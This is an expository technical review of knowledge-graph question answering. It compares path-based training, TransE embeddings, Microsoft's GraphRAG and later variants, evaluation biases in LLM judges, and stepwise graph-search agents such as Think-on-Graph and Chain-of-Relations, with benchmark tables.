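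A shortest path through a knowledge graph can reach the right answer without supporting it. Cattaneo and his co-authors give the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The correct path runs from Gregory to his child, then to the grandchild, then to "saint". But Gregory was also a saint, so the shortest path is a single hop that skips the grandchild. The problem grows with the number of hops, and on four-hop questions only 13% of the triples on shortest paths were needed to answer the question. Training the Reasoning on Graphs system on the correct paths instead of the shortest ones raised the share of questions answered correctly from 64% to 67%, and the share of fetched triples that were needed from 10% to 24%.

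*Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tackles the same problem without labelled paths. It first trains a small network, with about half a million weights, to score how well a relation path fits a question. The system collects candidate paths by searching outwards from the question's entity and groups all those that reach the same known answer. The network is trained to score each group well only as a whole, so it can score one path in a group higher than the others.

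Each path is then penalized for the wrong entities it reaches. Gao and colleagues call this penalty answer impurity, the fraction of a path's end points that are not correct answers. In the Oscar graph, *winner → worked with* ends at Hooper and Spielberg, and only Spielberg is correct, so its impurity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A path that reaches the correct answer by luck on one question tends to reach wrong entities on others, so over thousands of questions the network learns to score it lower.

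A language model then learns to write plans from these scores. At first it imitates the candidate paths in proportion to their scores. Later it writes its own paths, eight at a time, and each path's reward is its score if it reaches a correct answer and zero otherwise. Given a question, the model writes five plans for each entity, a program runs them on the graph, and GPT-4o uses the results to answer.

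One training question, for example, asks which language people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. GPT-4o, which a rival method uses to pick training paths, chose the path that goes directly from the newspaper to the language it is printed in. The scoring network ranked the path through the circulation area higher, which is what the question asks about. On a sample of questions with several candidate paths, the network ranked the reference path first 90% of the time on WebQSP and 72% on CWQ, compared with 89% and 57% for GPT-4o.

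Gao and colleagues also reran the older systems. In the table, "Hit" is the share of questions for which at least one returned answer is correct.

| System | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP Hit | CWQ F1 | CWQ Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 67.0 | 81.9 | 53.6 | 59.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.1 | 89.9 | 59.2 | 67.3 |
| Reward on Path | 81.9 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 71.1 |

The comparison with Reasoning on Graphs is not quite fair, since that system answers with LLaMA2-Chat-7B and the other two use GPT-4o. In a cleaner test, Gao and colleagues changed only the training of Reasoning on Graphs, using the paths their network scored highest, and its F1 rose by 5.4 points on WebQSP and 4.1 on CWQ. Against SubgraphRAG on WebQSP, Reward on Path gains about one point of Hit and almost six of F1, as one would expect if a short, precise prompt mostly keeps the model from adding wrong answers to right ones.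 On CWQ, however, the two gains are about equal. Reward on Path also uses 382 tokens per WebQSP question, compared with roughly 2,700 for SubgraphRAG.

However, the short prompt hides the intermediate entities from the reader, because Reward on Path gives the model only the starting entity, the relations and the list of end points. For the Oscar question, the line would be "Best Actor Oscar; *winner → worked with*; Hooper, Spielberg", which leaves out the actors. A program could recover them by running the plan again, but a reader cannot tell from the prompt who worked with whom.

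*Reliable Reasoning Path*, by Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), takes another approach to bad paths, which is to collect more and then throw some away. A language model writes plans as in Reasoning on Graphs. A second network, which follows relations through the graph both from the question towards the answer and backwards, adds paths that the language model may miss. The system then gives each path a score,

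S = λ₁S₁ + λ₂S₂

where S₁ measures how close the path is to the question in wording and S₂ how well it fits the structure of the graph. It drops paths below a threshold and lists the rest with the best first. On WebQSP the two parts count equally, while on CWQ the structural part has nine tenths of the weight.

With LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the system reached a Hits@1 of 90.0 and an F1 of 72.5 on WebQSP, and 64.5 and 56.5 on CWQ. Filtering and sorting account for only 1.7 points of the WebQSP Hits@1. These results can't be used to rank the system against Reward on Path, because the two teams used different answering models and ran their tests separately. The ranking shows which paths the system scored as most relevant, but the scores are vector similarities and don't explain why a path is relevant.

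### Wrong answers with the right path in the prompt

Better paths don't remove all the errors. Gao and colleagues examined every test question that Reward on Path answered imperfectly (F1 below 1). There were 490 on WebQSP, or 30% of the test, and 1,616 on CWQ, or 46%. They sorted these into path errors, where none of the generated plans matched the reference path, and reasoning errors, where the system had the reference path but GPT-4o still failed to return the correct answers. Reasoning errors made up 57.6% of the failures on WebQSP and 51.5% on CWQ, which is roughly one in six of all WebQSP questions and nearly one in four of all CWQ questions.

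Differences between the tasks may explain why these shares look inconsistent with the result for Cattaneo's small model, which almost never failed when it had the right triples. That model's prompt held only the facts it needed, and most of its questions had a single answer. GPT-4o received the end points of up to five plans for each entity and had to return every correct answer, so returning three of four counted as a failure.

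Some of the failures counted as reasoning errors probably have other causes. A question with an extra condition may need two paths, but one match was enough to keep a failure out of the path category, so the evidence for the condition could still have been missing. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) sorts 50 failures of another graph-searching system into five types and also finds reasoning errors the most common. It attributes them partly to correct answers that used a different name from the one in the answer key. The answer keys are also unreliable. Cattaneo and his co-authors cite an estimate that only 30 to 60% of the questions in popular test sets, including WebQSP and CWQ, are factually correct.

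The split also depends on the system. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) found the opposite pattern in their system. Most of its failures were retrieval gaps, and when the right entity was among the candidates, the language model generally picked it. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any entry in the key, so an incomplete list of answers could still count as correct.

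Even after these allowances, the model sometimes goes wrong despite having the facts it needed. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports the same problem with ordinary documents, where wrong outputs remain common even when the retrieved passages contain the evidence. It traces the computation inside the models and attributes many of the errors to a poor grasp of the question combined with too much reliance on the retrieved text. A correct path in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct. The reader has to compare the two, which is quick when the path is short.

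### Training on paths from the graph

Reasoning on Graphs uses both routes. Training puts the graph's relations into the model's weights so that it can write plans, while the facts about particular entities stay in the graph. Luo and colleagues chose this division because relations change much less often than entities do. If someone corrects Hooper's nationality in the graph, the next search will find the correction, but the model may need more training to use a new kind of relation. Cattaneo and his co-authors found that path-writing systems struggle with relations that were not in their training data.

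Other developers also put the facts into the model's weights. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3 14B on a medical graph. They turned paths of one to three hops into 24,660 multiple-choice questions, each with a written chain of reasoning. The model first learned to imitate most of these chains. On the remaining questions, roughly 5,000, it wrote its own reasoning and received a reward that depended on both the answer and the path.

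A correct choice earned 0.1 and a wrong one cost 1. The path part of the reward depends on coverage, the share of the words naming the path's entities that turn up in the model's reasoning:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of them appear, up to a maximum of 1.5

The path from Best Actor Oscar through Day-Lewis and Spielberg to the United States contains four names, each counted here as one word for simplicity. A chain of reasoning that mentions three of them has a coverage of 0.75 and scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, minus a penalty for any repetition.

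Word matching rewards a model for mentioning the right entities but does not check what the model says about them. "Spielberg directed Day-Lewis" and "Day-Lewis directed Spielberg" earn the same reward, so the reversed-relation mistake that Li and Song describe would not be penalized unless it led to a wrong answer. Still, word matching did better than the alternatives. When Kansal and Jha tried rewarding the apparent quality and length of the reasoning, the model learned to produce long, unhelpful chains.

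The trained model was tested on unseen questions of up to five hops. On the hardest ones, it beat much larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models when the paper came out in January 2026. So a model can learn from short paths how to build longer ones. However, the training questions and rewards came from the same graph as the test, and the test questions gave four answer options, which doctors don't get with real patients.

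This model does not consult a graph when it answers. It can write "the tumour causes diarrhoea, which causes protein loss", which may look exactly like a graph path, but the words come from the model's weights. A program could later check each step against the medical graph to show whether the chain is valid, but the chain would still not be a record of where the answer came from.

### Entities and relations as vectors

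Another way to train on a graph drops the language altogether. A graph embedding gives each entity and each relation a vector, and sets the numbers so that true triples satisfy a simple equation. The best-known early method is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It treats a relation as a step from one point to another. For a triple (h, l, t), training aims for

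**h** + **l** ≈ **t**

and the distance d(**h** + **l**, **t**) measures how far the triple is from fitting. A small distance means that the triple is plausible.

In a two-dimensional example, let Day-Lewis be (0.8, 0.6), Spielberg (0.28, 0.96) and Hooper (−0.8, −0.6), and let *worked with* be (−0.8, 0.4). Each person's vector has length one, as the method requires. Day-Lewis plus *worked with* is (0, 1), which is 0.28 from Spielberg and 1.79 from Hooper. By this measure, Spielberg is much more likely than Hooper to have worked with Day-Lewis.

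To find such vectors, training compares each true triple with a corrupted copy in which a random entity replaces the head or the tail. The loss for a pair is

[γ + d(**h** + **l**, **t**) − d(**h**′ + **l**, **t**′)]₊

where the primes mark the corrupted copy, γ is a margin and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. With a margin of 1, the pair above gives 1 + 0.28 − 1.79, which is negative, so the loss is zero and nothing moves. If Hooper sat at (0.6, 0.8) instead, his distance would be only 0.63 and the loss 0.65, and training would push him away.

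The goal is to predict missing triples. Bordes and colleagues tested this on a subset of Freebase with 14,951 entities by removing one end of each test triple and ranking every entity as a replacement. The correct entity ranked in the top ten 47% of the time. That is impressive for a method with only one vector per entity and one per relation, but far too low to treat its guesses as facts.

The simplicity also has a drawback. Working together is mutual, so a fuller graph would also contain (Spielberg, worked with, Day-Lewis). But if **h** + **l** = **t** and **t** + **l** = **h**, then 2**l** = 0, and the two men must have the same vector. Later embedding methods use other equations to avoid problems like this.

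El Khatib and Difallah's system combines embeddings with the prompt route. It uses an embedding to propose entities that a missing triple might lead to, and a language model picks from the list. When they removed 40% of the triples that each WebQSP question needed, the system with GPT-3.5 scored a Hits@1 of 77.6, compared with 62.0 without the embedding. GPT-3.5 scored 76.0 with no graph. A path that contains a proposed link is not valid in the sense used here, because one of its triples is not in the graph. A reader needs to know which link was proposed, and the only explanation the system could provide for it is that two points lie close together in the embedding.

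### Penalties for broken rules

Training can teach a network rules as well as facts, usually through a loss term that grows when the network's outputs break a rule. Logic tensor networks, from Kautz's type 5, take a similar approach. In the smoking example, the rule that smoking causes cancer scored 0.2 for one person, 0.8 short of full truth. If the developers give the rule a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.4 to the loss, and training will push the network toward a higher truth value for "this person has cancer".

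A rule can be expressed as a condition on embedding vectors. A father's father is a paternal grandfather, so in TransE, adding the *father* vector twice should give the *paternal grandfather* vector. If *father* is (0.1, 0.5) and *paternal grandfather* is (0.3, 0.9), adding *father* twice gives (0.2, 1.0), and the penalty is the distance between (0.2, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.9), about 0.14.

Anyone can read such a rule, because a person wrote it down, but its effect on the trained network is much less clear. The penalty for breaking the rule competes with the rest of the loss during training, so the finished network may follow the rule in most cases and break it in some. Nothing checks the network's answers against the rule after training, and if an answer breaks it, no recorded step shows where.

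### Correcting a fact

Suppose the Oscar graph wrongly listed Hooper as American. If the facts are supplied through the prompt, a reader who sees the path can find the faulty triple, look up its provenance if the graph records it, and correct it. Later prompts that include the triple will then have the corrected version. The model might still ignore it, which is a separate problem that researchers can test for.

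A trained model has no separate triple that developers can edit. They can train it again on the corrected fact, but the weights that store Hooper's nationality also store many other facts. TransE has the same problem on a smaller scale. It gives Hooper a single vector, which every triple about him uses, so moving the vector to fix his nationality also shifts the model's predictions about his colleagues. Xiao and colleagues warn that training new facts into a language model can cause fresh hallucinations or make it forget older knowledge, especially where the new fact contradicts an old one. Developers would then have to test the model on other questions to find out what else had changed, whereas an edit to a graph changes one line that they can see.

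## Building the graph from text with a language model

Volunteers spent years building Freebase and Wikidata, but most companies and hospitals have only documents. A language model can extract a graph from those documents. Systems that answer questions from such a graph are called GraphRAG, after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching material and putting it in a model's prompt.

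Ordinary RAG cuts the documents into passages, computes a vector for each, and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This works well when one or two passages contain the answer, but badly for a question like "What are the main themes in these documents?", because the answer draws on all of them.

### Microsoft's procedure

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) presents Microsoft's GraphRAG, which was designed for broad questions of that kind. Later researchers reuse its steps or compare their own systems with it. GraphRAG has six steps.

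1. **Split the text.** A program cuts the documents into chunks of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. Longer chunks need fewer calls to the model, but the model then misses more. In one test, GPT-4 found almost twice as many mentions of entities in 600-token chunks as in 2,400-token ones.
2. **Extract.** The model lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each. The program asks whether the model missed any entities. If the reply is yes, it tells the model that it missed many and asks for the rest.
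3. **Merge duplicates.** Entities with exactly the same name become one node, and the model condenses their descriptions. Repeated relationships become one edge, weighted by the number of repeats.
4. **Group.** The Leiden algorithm finds communities, which are groups of closely connected entities. It then splits each community into smaller ones until it can split no further.
5. **Summarize.** The model writes a report on each community from the descriptions of its entities and relationships. If a large community's descriptions don't fit in the prompt, reports on its sub-communities replace some of them.
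6. **Answer.** The program shuffles the reports from one level into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program drops the zeros and puts the rest in one prompt, most helpful first, and the model writes the final answer.

Edge and colleagues illustrate the extraction step with a short news item about the chipmaker NeoChip. The item reports that NeoChip's shares surged in their first week of trading and that Quantum Systems acquired the company, "previously a private entity", in 2016. From this the model extracts two entities and a relationship, described as "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded."

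The relationship is written as a sentence, while an edge in Freebase has a fixed relation such as *nationality*. A language model can read the sentence, but a search program can't match it to a plan like *winner → worked with*.

### Later versions

Several later systems keep the extracted graph but drop the community reports. LightRAG extracts keywords from the question, finds the matching entities and relationships, and fetches them with their immediate neighbours and source text. FastGraphRAG uses PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, to rank what it finds. HippoRAG 2 uses the graph only as an index, finding the relevant entities and then giving the model the original passages connected to them.

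None of these has fully replaced Microsoft's system. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Microsoft's GraphRAG covers the most material but is wordy and resource-intensive to prepare, while LightRAG needs few resources but lets in more noise. It describes PathRAG, which fetches selected paths, as the most precise but slow to search.

*AutoGraph-R1* (2025) improves extraction by training the extracting model with rewards for graphs that help answer questions. This training raised average F1 by up to 4.39 points over the same kind of model without it.

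### Extracted triples as evidence

A path through a curated graph can fail to support an answer even if all its triples are true. With an extracted graph, the triples are also in doubt, because a language model wrote them. The NeoChip item does not mention Quantum Systems giving up its ownership when the shares began trading, and a company can list its shares and keep a majority owner. The words "until NeoChip became publicly traded" are the model's inference, and Edge and colleagues present them as an example of what the extraction should produce. They acknowledge that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the text. A path through this edge is valid because the edge is in the graph, but looking it up shows only that the model wrote the claim earlier.

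Extraction errors are fairly common. For *SocraticKG* (2026), five people checked every triple that several methods had extracted from three documents. The text supported 83% of the triples from Microsoft's GraphRAG and 88% of those from a simpler method that extracts triples directly. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026) reports similar figures for a method that adds triples linking different chunks. A judging model rated 84% of a sample of these triples as accurate and 82% as supported by the cited chunk. If 83% of triples are right and the errors are independent, all three triples in a three-hop path are right 0.83³ ≈ 57% of the time. The real figure depends on which triples a system fetches, but it falls with each added hop.

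Extraction also loses information. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loss, the first being triples that the model misses. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) extracted graphs from the documents behind two standard question sets, and only about 65% of the correct answers appeared in the graphs as entities. The closed-world assumption is therefore particularly unsafe here, since a fact missing from the graph may still be in the documents.

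The second kind is loss of context. The triple (Quantum Systems, owned, NeoChip) drops the dates, so a reader can't tell when the ownership began or whether it ended. Merging by exact name can also break paths. If one document uses "Best Actor Oscar" and another "Academy Award for Best Actor", the graph gets two nodes, and a path that reaches one can't use the facts attached to the other. Edge and colleagues say their system copes well with duplicates because these usually land in the same community, which helps with reports but doesn't reconnect the paths.

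Linking each triple to its source passage does much to solve these problems. *Multimodal CoLRAG-TF* (2026), for example, stores the text block, chapter and volume that each triple came from, so a reader can open the passage and check whether it supports the triple.

Tracing an answer back to its evidence takes more steps in Microsoft's GraphRAG. The final answer cites reports by number, and the reports cite numbered entities and relationships. The instructions for writing reports include a worked example about an organization holding a march in a plaza. The sample report calls the organization "a potential source of threat, depending on their objectives", and cites two relationships, one for the organization holding a march at the plaza and one for it organizing the march. Both citations lead to real records, but neither mentions a threat.

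The instructions for the final answer also ask the model to "incorporate any relevant general knowledge", but forbid claims without supporting evidence. Knowledge stored in the model's parameters can therefore appear in an answer alongside cited claims. *TRIAGE* warns that when retrieval misses something, a model may fill the gap from memory, making the failure look like a success.

Huang and colleagues try to repair the graph after extraction. For each triple it retrieves, their system searches the documents that mention the two entities and attaches the sentence whose vector is closest to the triple's. The model then answers the question, lists any missing information, and searches the documents for new triples to add, for up to 20 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, the system exactly matched the expected answer on 59.8% of questions in one multi-hop set, versus 33.9% for plain retrieval. On a harder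 set it scored 30.3%, compared with 18.9% for Microsoft's GraphRAG.

Those gains come from both repairs together. The attached sentence is a less reliable record of a triple's source than a link saved during extraction, because the system picks the sentence most similar to the triple. That may not be the sentence the triple came from, and the system attaches one even if no sentence supports the triple.

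The passages an answer cites are a better guide for a reader than all the passages the system fetched. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) found that only 12 to 23% of the passages GraphRAG fetched were relevant, but 48 to 65% of the passages its answers cited were. GraphRAG was the worst system tested on the relevance of fetched passages and the best or tied for best on the relevance of cited ones. Even so, a third to a half of its citations pointed to the wrong passage.

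### How much better than plain retrieval?

Edge and colleagues tested their system on podcast transcripts and news articles, with 125 questions for each set. The questions were broad and had no answer key, so a language model compared answers in pairs. It rated the answers that drew on the whole collection as more comprehensive than those from plain retrieval in 72 to 83% of comparisons.

Most of this advantage remains without the graph. Edge and colleagues also ran the last step on the raw text, with no graph or reports. Answers contained 31 to 34 factual claims with or without the graph, a statistically insignificant difference, while those from plain retrieval contained 25 to 27. The graph did reduce the amount of text the model had to read, as the top-level reports used over 97% fewer tokens per question than the full text.

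Relying on a model as judge turned out to be a bigger problem. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, identified three biases in the usual procedure:

- **Position bias.** The judge favours whichever answer comes first. When they compared LightRAG's answers with other answers from LightRAG, the win rates could differ by more than 30 points depending on the order.
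- **Length bias.** The judge favours longer answers. Among answers averaging about 200 tokens, an extra 25 tokens could open a gap of over 50 points in the win rate.
- **Trial bias.** The judge's verdicts change from run to run. In five comparisons of plain retrieval with FastGraphRAG on the same questions, each system won twice and one run ended in a tie.

The questions were poor too. The usual method has a model write questions from the beginnings and ends of documents. For a Harry Potter novel, it produced "What quantitative methods can predict box office success from dataset analysis?", which can't be answered from the novel. Zeng and colleagues instead picked entities, relationships or larger parts of an extracted graph and had a model write questions from these and their source text. Forty readers rated the new questions 4.40 out of 5 for whether they could be answered from the text,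 compared with 2.92 for the old ones.

To correct the biases, Zeng and colleagues judged each pair of answers in both orders, had the system with the shorter answer write a new one of matching length, repeated everything 25 times and allowed ties. They tested on three collections of university textbooks. On the agriculture books, LightRAG's win rate against plain retrieval was 39.1%, down from the 66.7% its developers had reported. Overall, FastGraphRAG came first, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, plain retrieval and LightRAG. FastGraphRAG led LightRAG by 21 points and Microsoft's system led it by 11, but every other pair was less than 8 points apart. If anything, the questions should have favoured the graph systems, because the questions came from facts that a model had successfully extracted.

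For question answering, Han and colleagues used question sets with answer keys instead of a judge. They gave every system passages of about 256 tokens, built the graphs with GPT-4o-mini and had the open model Llama 3.1 8B write the answers. Most questions in Natural Questions require a single fact, while those in HotPotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several. Local search in Microsoft's GraphRAG fetches matching entities and low-level reports, and global search fetches only high-level reports. The table gives F1 for Natural Questions and HotPotQA, and the percentage of correct answers for MultiHop-RAG.

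| System | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Extracted triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Plain retrieval is slightly better for single facts, and the best graph systems are slightly better for multi-hop questions. The graph systems' largest gain is on questions about the order of events in MultiHop-RAG, where local search got 51% right and plain retrieval got 31%. Triples alone do very badly, which is unfortunate for explanation because they are the part a reader can follow as a path.

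Some MultiHop-RAG questions have no answer in the documents, and the model should say so. It did this 96% of the time with plain retrieval, 80% with local search and 19% with global search. Reports on broad themes seem to give the model enough related material to answer when it should decline.

The two approaches also succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with local search and 11.6% only with plain retrieval. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, putting both kinds of evidence in one prompt improved on the best single system by 6.4%.

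Part of the graph's advantage comes from longer prompts. On MultiHop-RAG, local search gave the model 9,770 tokens per question, while plain retrieval gave it 3,631. With the 70B model, local search led 71.2% to 65.8%, but plain retrieval reached 71.0% when Han and colleagues let it fetch about as much text. They stress that the graph still did better on questions about time, 49% to 44%, but its overall lead had almost vanished.

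The position bias also appeared with meeting summaries. With GPT-4o as judge, local search won 97% of comparisons for comprehensiveness with the answers in one order and 12% with the order reversed. A newer judge, GPT-5.4, was less sensitive to the order but still affected by it.

A comparison from October 2026, *Beyond Similarity Search*, is more favourable to graphs. It tested three systems on 20 questions about companies and their filings, with three attempts at each question. The number of questions answered correctly on all three attempts was 16 for GraphRAG, 10 for a model that writes database queries, and 3 for plain retrieval. GraphRAG did best against the others on questions that combine several relationships with text, passing 14 of 15 attempts while the others passed none. But on totals and averages over thousands of companies, it passed only 6 of 15, while the database queries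 passed all 15.

Plain retrieval scored low partly because of how the answers were marked. On questions about a single document, 12 of its 15 attempts named the right company and the right risks but failed because they cited no filing. Citations matter for explanation, but a better prompt might have fixed much of this problem. The test had 20 questions in four hand-picked categories, so the totals are weak evidence about other uses.

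### What it costs to build

Plain retrieval only computes vectors for its passages, while GraphRAG also has a language model read every document. Han and colleagues prepared the MultiHop-RAG articles for plain retrieval in 135 seconds. Microsoft's GraphRAG took 5,560 seconds, about 41 times as long, and the system that fetches triples took 7,702 seconds. *RAGU* (2026) estimates that building Microsoft's graph for 100,000 documents costs roughly $10,000, compared with about $100 using a small model on local hardware, though the first figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

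A graph can raise or lower the number of tokens used per question, depending on the system's design. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's GraphRAG used about 326,000 tokens per question, FastGraphRAG 16,500 and plain retrieval 4,200. A system that fetches only a few triples can use fewer tokens than plain retrieval. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), extracting graphs from 51 million characters of text cost €72, after which the average prompt contained 875 tokens instead of 2,814. Such a graph can save more money than it cost to build if people ask enough questions, provided that the answers are as good.

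Developers can also save on extraction. LazyGraphRAG builds its graph without a language model, and *E^2GraphRAG* (2025) reports similar results from three conventional language-processing tools, the fastest of which needs no graphics processor. But Han and colleagues found that a better extractor can be worth paying for. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1% with the 70B model writing the answers, but didn't improve with the 8B model.

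## Letting the model search the graph step by step

Reasoning on Graphs writes its plans before searching the graph around the question. If none of the plans fits the starting entities, the search finds nothing and the system cannot try again. An agent avoids this by searching one step at a time. A program lists the options at the current point in the graph, the language model picks one, and they repeat this from the new point until the model ends the search.

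### Early agents, 2023 to 2024

*StructGPT* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT two functions for exploring a graph. One lists the relations attached to an entity, and the other fetches the triples that use the relations ChatGPT has picked. ChatGPT then judges whether it has enough information to answer or needs another hop. The method raised ChatGPT's Hits@1 on WebQSP by 11.4 points, to 72.6.

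Later researchers routinely use another system from that year, *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), as a baseline. In it, the model runs a beam search, which follows several paths at once but keeps only the N most promising at each step. Sun, Xu and colleagues set N to 3 and allowed at most three rounds.

1. The model picks out the entities named in the question, up to N of them.
2. A program lists every relation attached to those entities, in either direction.
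3. The model scores the relations against the question and keeps the best N.
4. The program fetches the entities that those relations lead to.
5. The model scores the entities and keeps the best N, so each surviving path is now one triple longer.
6. The model judges whether the paths contain enough to answer. If they do, it writes the answer from them. If not, the loop returns to step 2 and continues from the new entities.
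7. If the last round ends without enough evidence, the model ignores the paths and answers from its parametric knowledge.

Each round needs at most N calls to the model for relations, N for entities and one for the judgement in step 6. One more call writes the answer, so a search of D rounds takes at most

D(2N + 1) + 1 = 2ND + D + 1

calls, which is 22 when N and D are both 3. The number of neighbours doesn't affect this limit, because the program puts all of an entity's neighbours in one prompt. Many searches also stop early. The average was 11.2 calls on WebQSP and 14.3 on CWQ.

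One of the paper's examples asks about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. In the first round, the model keeps *capital of*, *country* and *territory*, which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The graph has no *majority party* relation for Australia, but the search finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplies Albanese's party from its parametric knowledge.

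Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, and it does help accuracy. But the path ends at Albanese, one hop short of the answer, and the graph doesn't contain the last hop. They found that roughly 20% of the system's correct answers relied on the model's parametric knowledge alone, and about another 7% combined it with the paths. Still, compared with GPT-4 alone, the method with GPT-4 raised Hits@1 from 67.3 to 82.6 on WebQSP and from 46.0 to 69.5 on CWQ. The CWQ result is for the better of two versions of the method.

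*Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) lets the model revise its search. The model first breaks the question into smaller goals, then keeps as many relations and entities as seem useful instead of a fixed number. It stores everything found so far in a memory, and after each round it can go back to an entity it had passed over.

All three systems are now outdated. Their developers built them around ChatGPT and GPT-4, which couldn't manage a long search alone, so each system needed a separate prompt for every small decision.

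### Ninety-four missing actors

Cutting the list of entities in step 5 is called pruning, and it can discard the right entity when that entity looks no different from the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues show this with the Oscar question. The toy graph has two Best Actor winners, but the full graph has 97. A beam of three discards 94 of them before the search reaches any directors, so the search can't find a director who worked only with those 94.

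Some arithmetic shows how bad this is. If the three survivors were a random pick, a director who had worked with one winner would stay reachable with a probability of 3/97, or about 3%. A director who had worked with five winners would have a probability of

1 − (92 × 91 × 90) / (97 × 96 × 95) ≈ 15%

At this stage, a model bases its choice on little more than the actors' names, and an actor's fame doesn't indicate the nationality of the directors he worked with.

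Freebase identifies each entity by a code, and some entities have no readable name, so the model may see "m.0f4vbz" instead of "Adrien Brody". Pruning can also fail when all the names are present, as in an example from Chen and colleagues. The question was which of Taylor Swift's songs won an American Music Award. The model could keep only three songs and had no information yet about awards. It kept "The Joker And The Queen", "Shake It Off" and "Cruel Summer", dropped the correct answer, "Blank Space", and eventually answered "Love Story".

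Results in the Think-on-Graph paper support the same conclusion. The method's second version doesn't ask the model to score entities. It shows the model everything the chosen relations lead to, and if the search has to continue, it keeps three entities at random. With ChatGPT, this version scored within two points of the first on both WebQSP and CWQ, using at most 13 model calls instead of 22. Having the model choose entities therefore helped very little on these questions. Keeping several paths helped a lot. When the search kept only the best path, Hits@1 fell from 58.8 to 30.1 on a sample of CWQ and from 76.2 to 46.1 on a sample of WebQSP.

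Another group, in *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph*, also names the premature loss of correct candidates as a main weakness of step-by-step search.

### Searching over relations instead of entities

If pruning entities is the problem, one remedy is to have the model choose only relations, as Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) did in *Chain-of-Relations*. In August 2026 they extended the method into Compositional Chain-of-Relations, which also checks conditions against the graph. The Oscar question comes from that later work.

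The search builds a main chain, a sequence of relations from the question's entity to the candidate answers. For the Oscar question, the program lists the relations that lead from Best Actor Oscar. The model scores them for how well they fit the question and the chain so far, and the best three go on a stack, a list from which the system always takes the top item, here *winner*. The program then lists the relations that lead from any of the 97 winners, without naming them. The model scores *worked with* highest, and the chain becomes *winner → worked with*.

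After each extension, the model judges whether the chain is correct and complete. If the chain is wrong, the system drops it and takes the next one from the stack. If it is correct but incomplete, the model judges whether it has reached the kind of thing the question asks for, here directors. If it hasn't, the chain needs another relation. If it has, the missing part must be a condition, so the system starts a constraint chain.

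To do that, the model rewrites the leftover condition as the question "Among all directors, who is from America?" It also decides whether the condition applies to the actors or the directors on the main chain. The same search over relations then finds *nationality*, and the model picks the United States as the required value. The program runs the two chains as a single query, which returns the candidates that also meet the condition. On the toy graph, this gives Spielberg, as the hand calculation did.

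If the system builds a main chain but can't build a constraint chain, the model uses its parametric knowledge to remove wrong candidates from the list. Building a constraint chain fails for some conditions about dates or comparisons, which may have no matching relation. If the main chain fails too, the model answers the question directly.

This design still prunes the search, and a relation that misses the top three at its step is never reconsidered. But an actor has far fewer kinds of relation than an award has winners, and relation names give the model much more information about where a path leads than a list of unfamiliar people's names would.

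### Accuracy and cost

The table gives Hits@1 with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already very old in 2026. GrailQA is another set of Freebase questions, nearly all with an extra condition, and QALD10 is a small set on Wikidata. Liu and colleagues copied the scores for the two earlier agents from those agents' papers.

| System | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA | QALD10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 60.5 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
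| Think-on-Graph | 76.2 | 58.9 | 68.7 | 50.2 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 82.0 | 63.2 | 76.5 | – |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 85.1 | 66.0 | 79.8 | 67.9 |

The new system also beats trained systems on CWQ in Hits@1, but a system with a trained retriever has a higher F1, 60.6 to 57.5.

Liu and colleagues then ran all three agents with GPT-4.1-mini, which makes the comparison fairer. On 500 CWQ questions with an extra condition, Think-on-Graph reached a Hits@1 of 50.8, Plan-on-Graph 54.2 and the new system 68.4. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the new system rose only to 70.2. They didn't run the older agents with that model, so the experiment doesn't test whether better models also make up for bad pruning.

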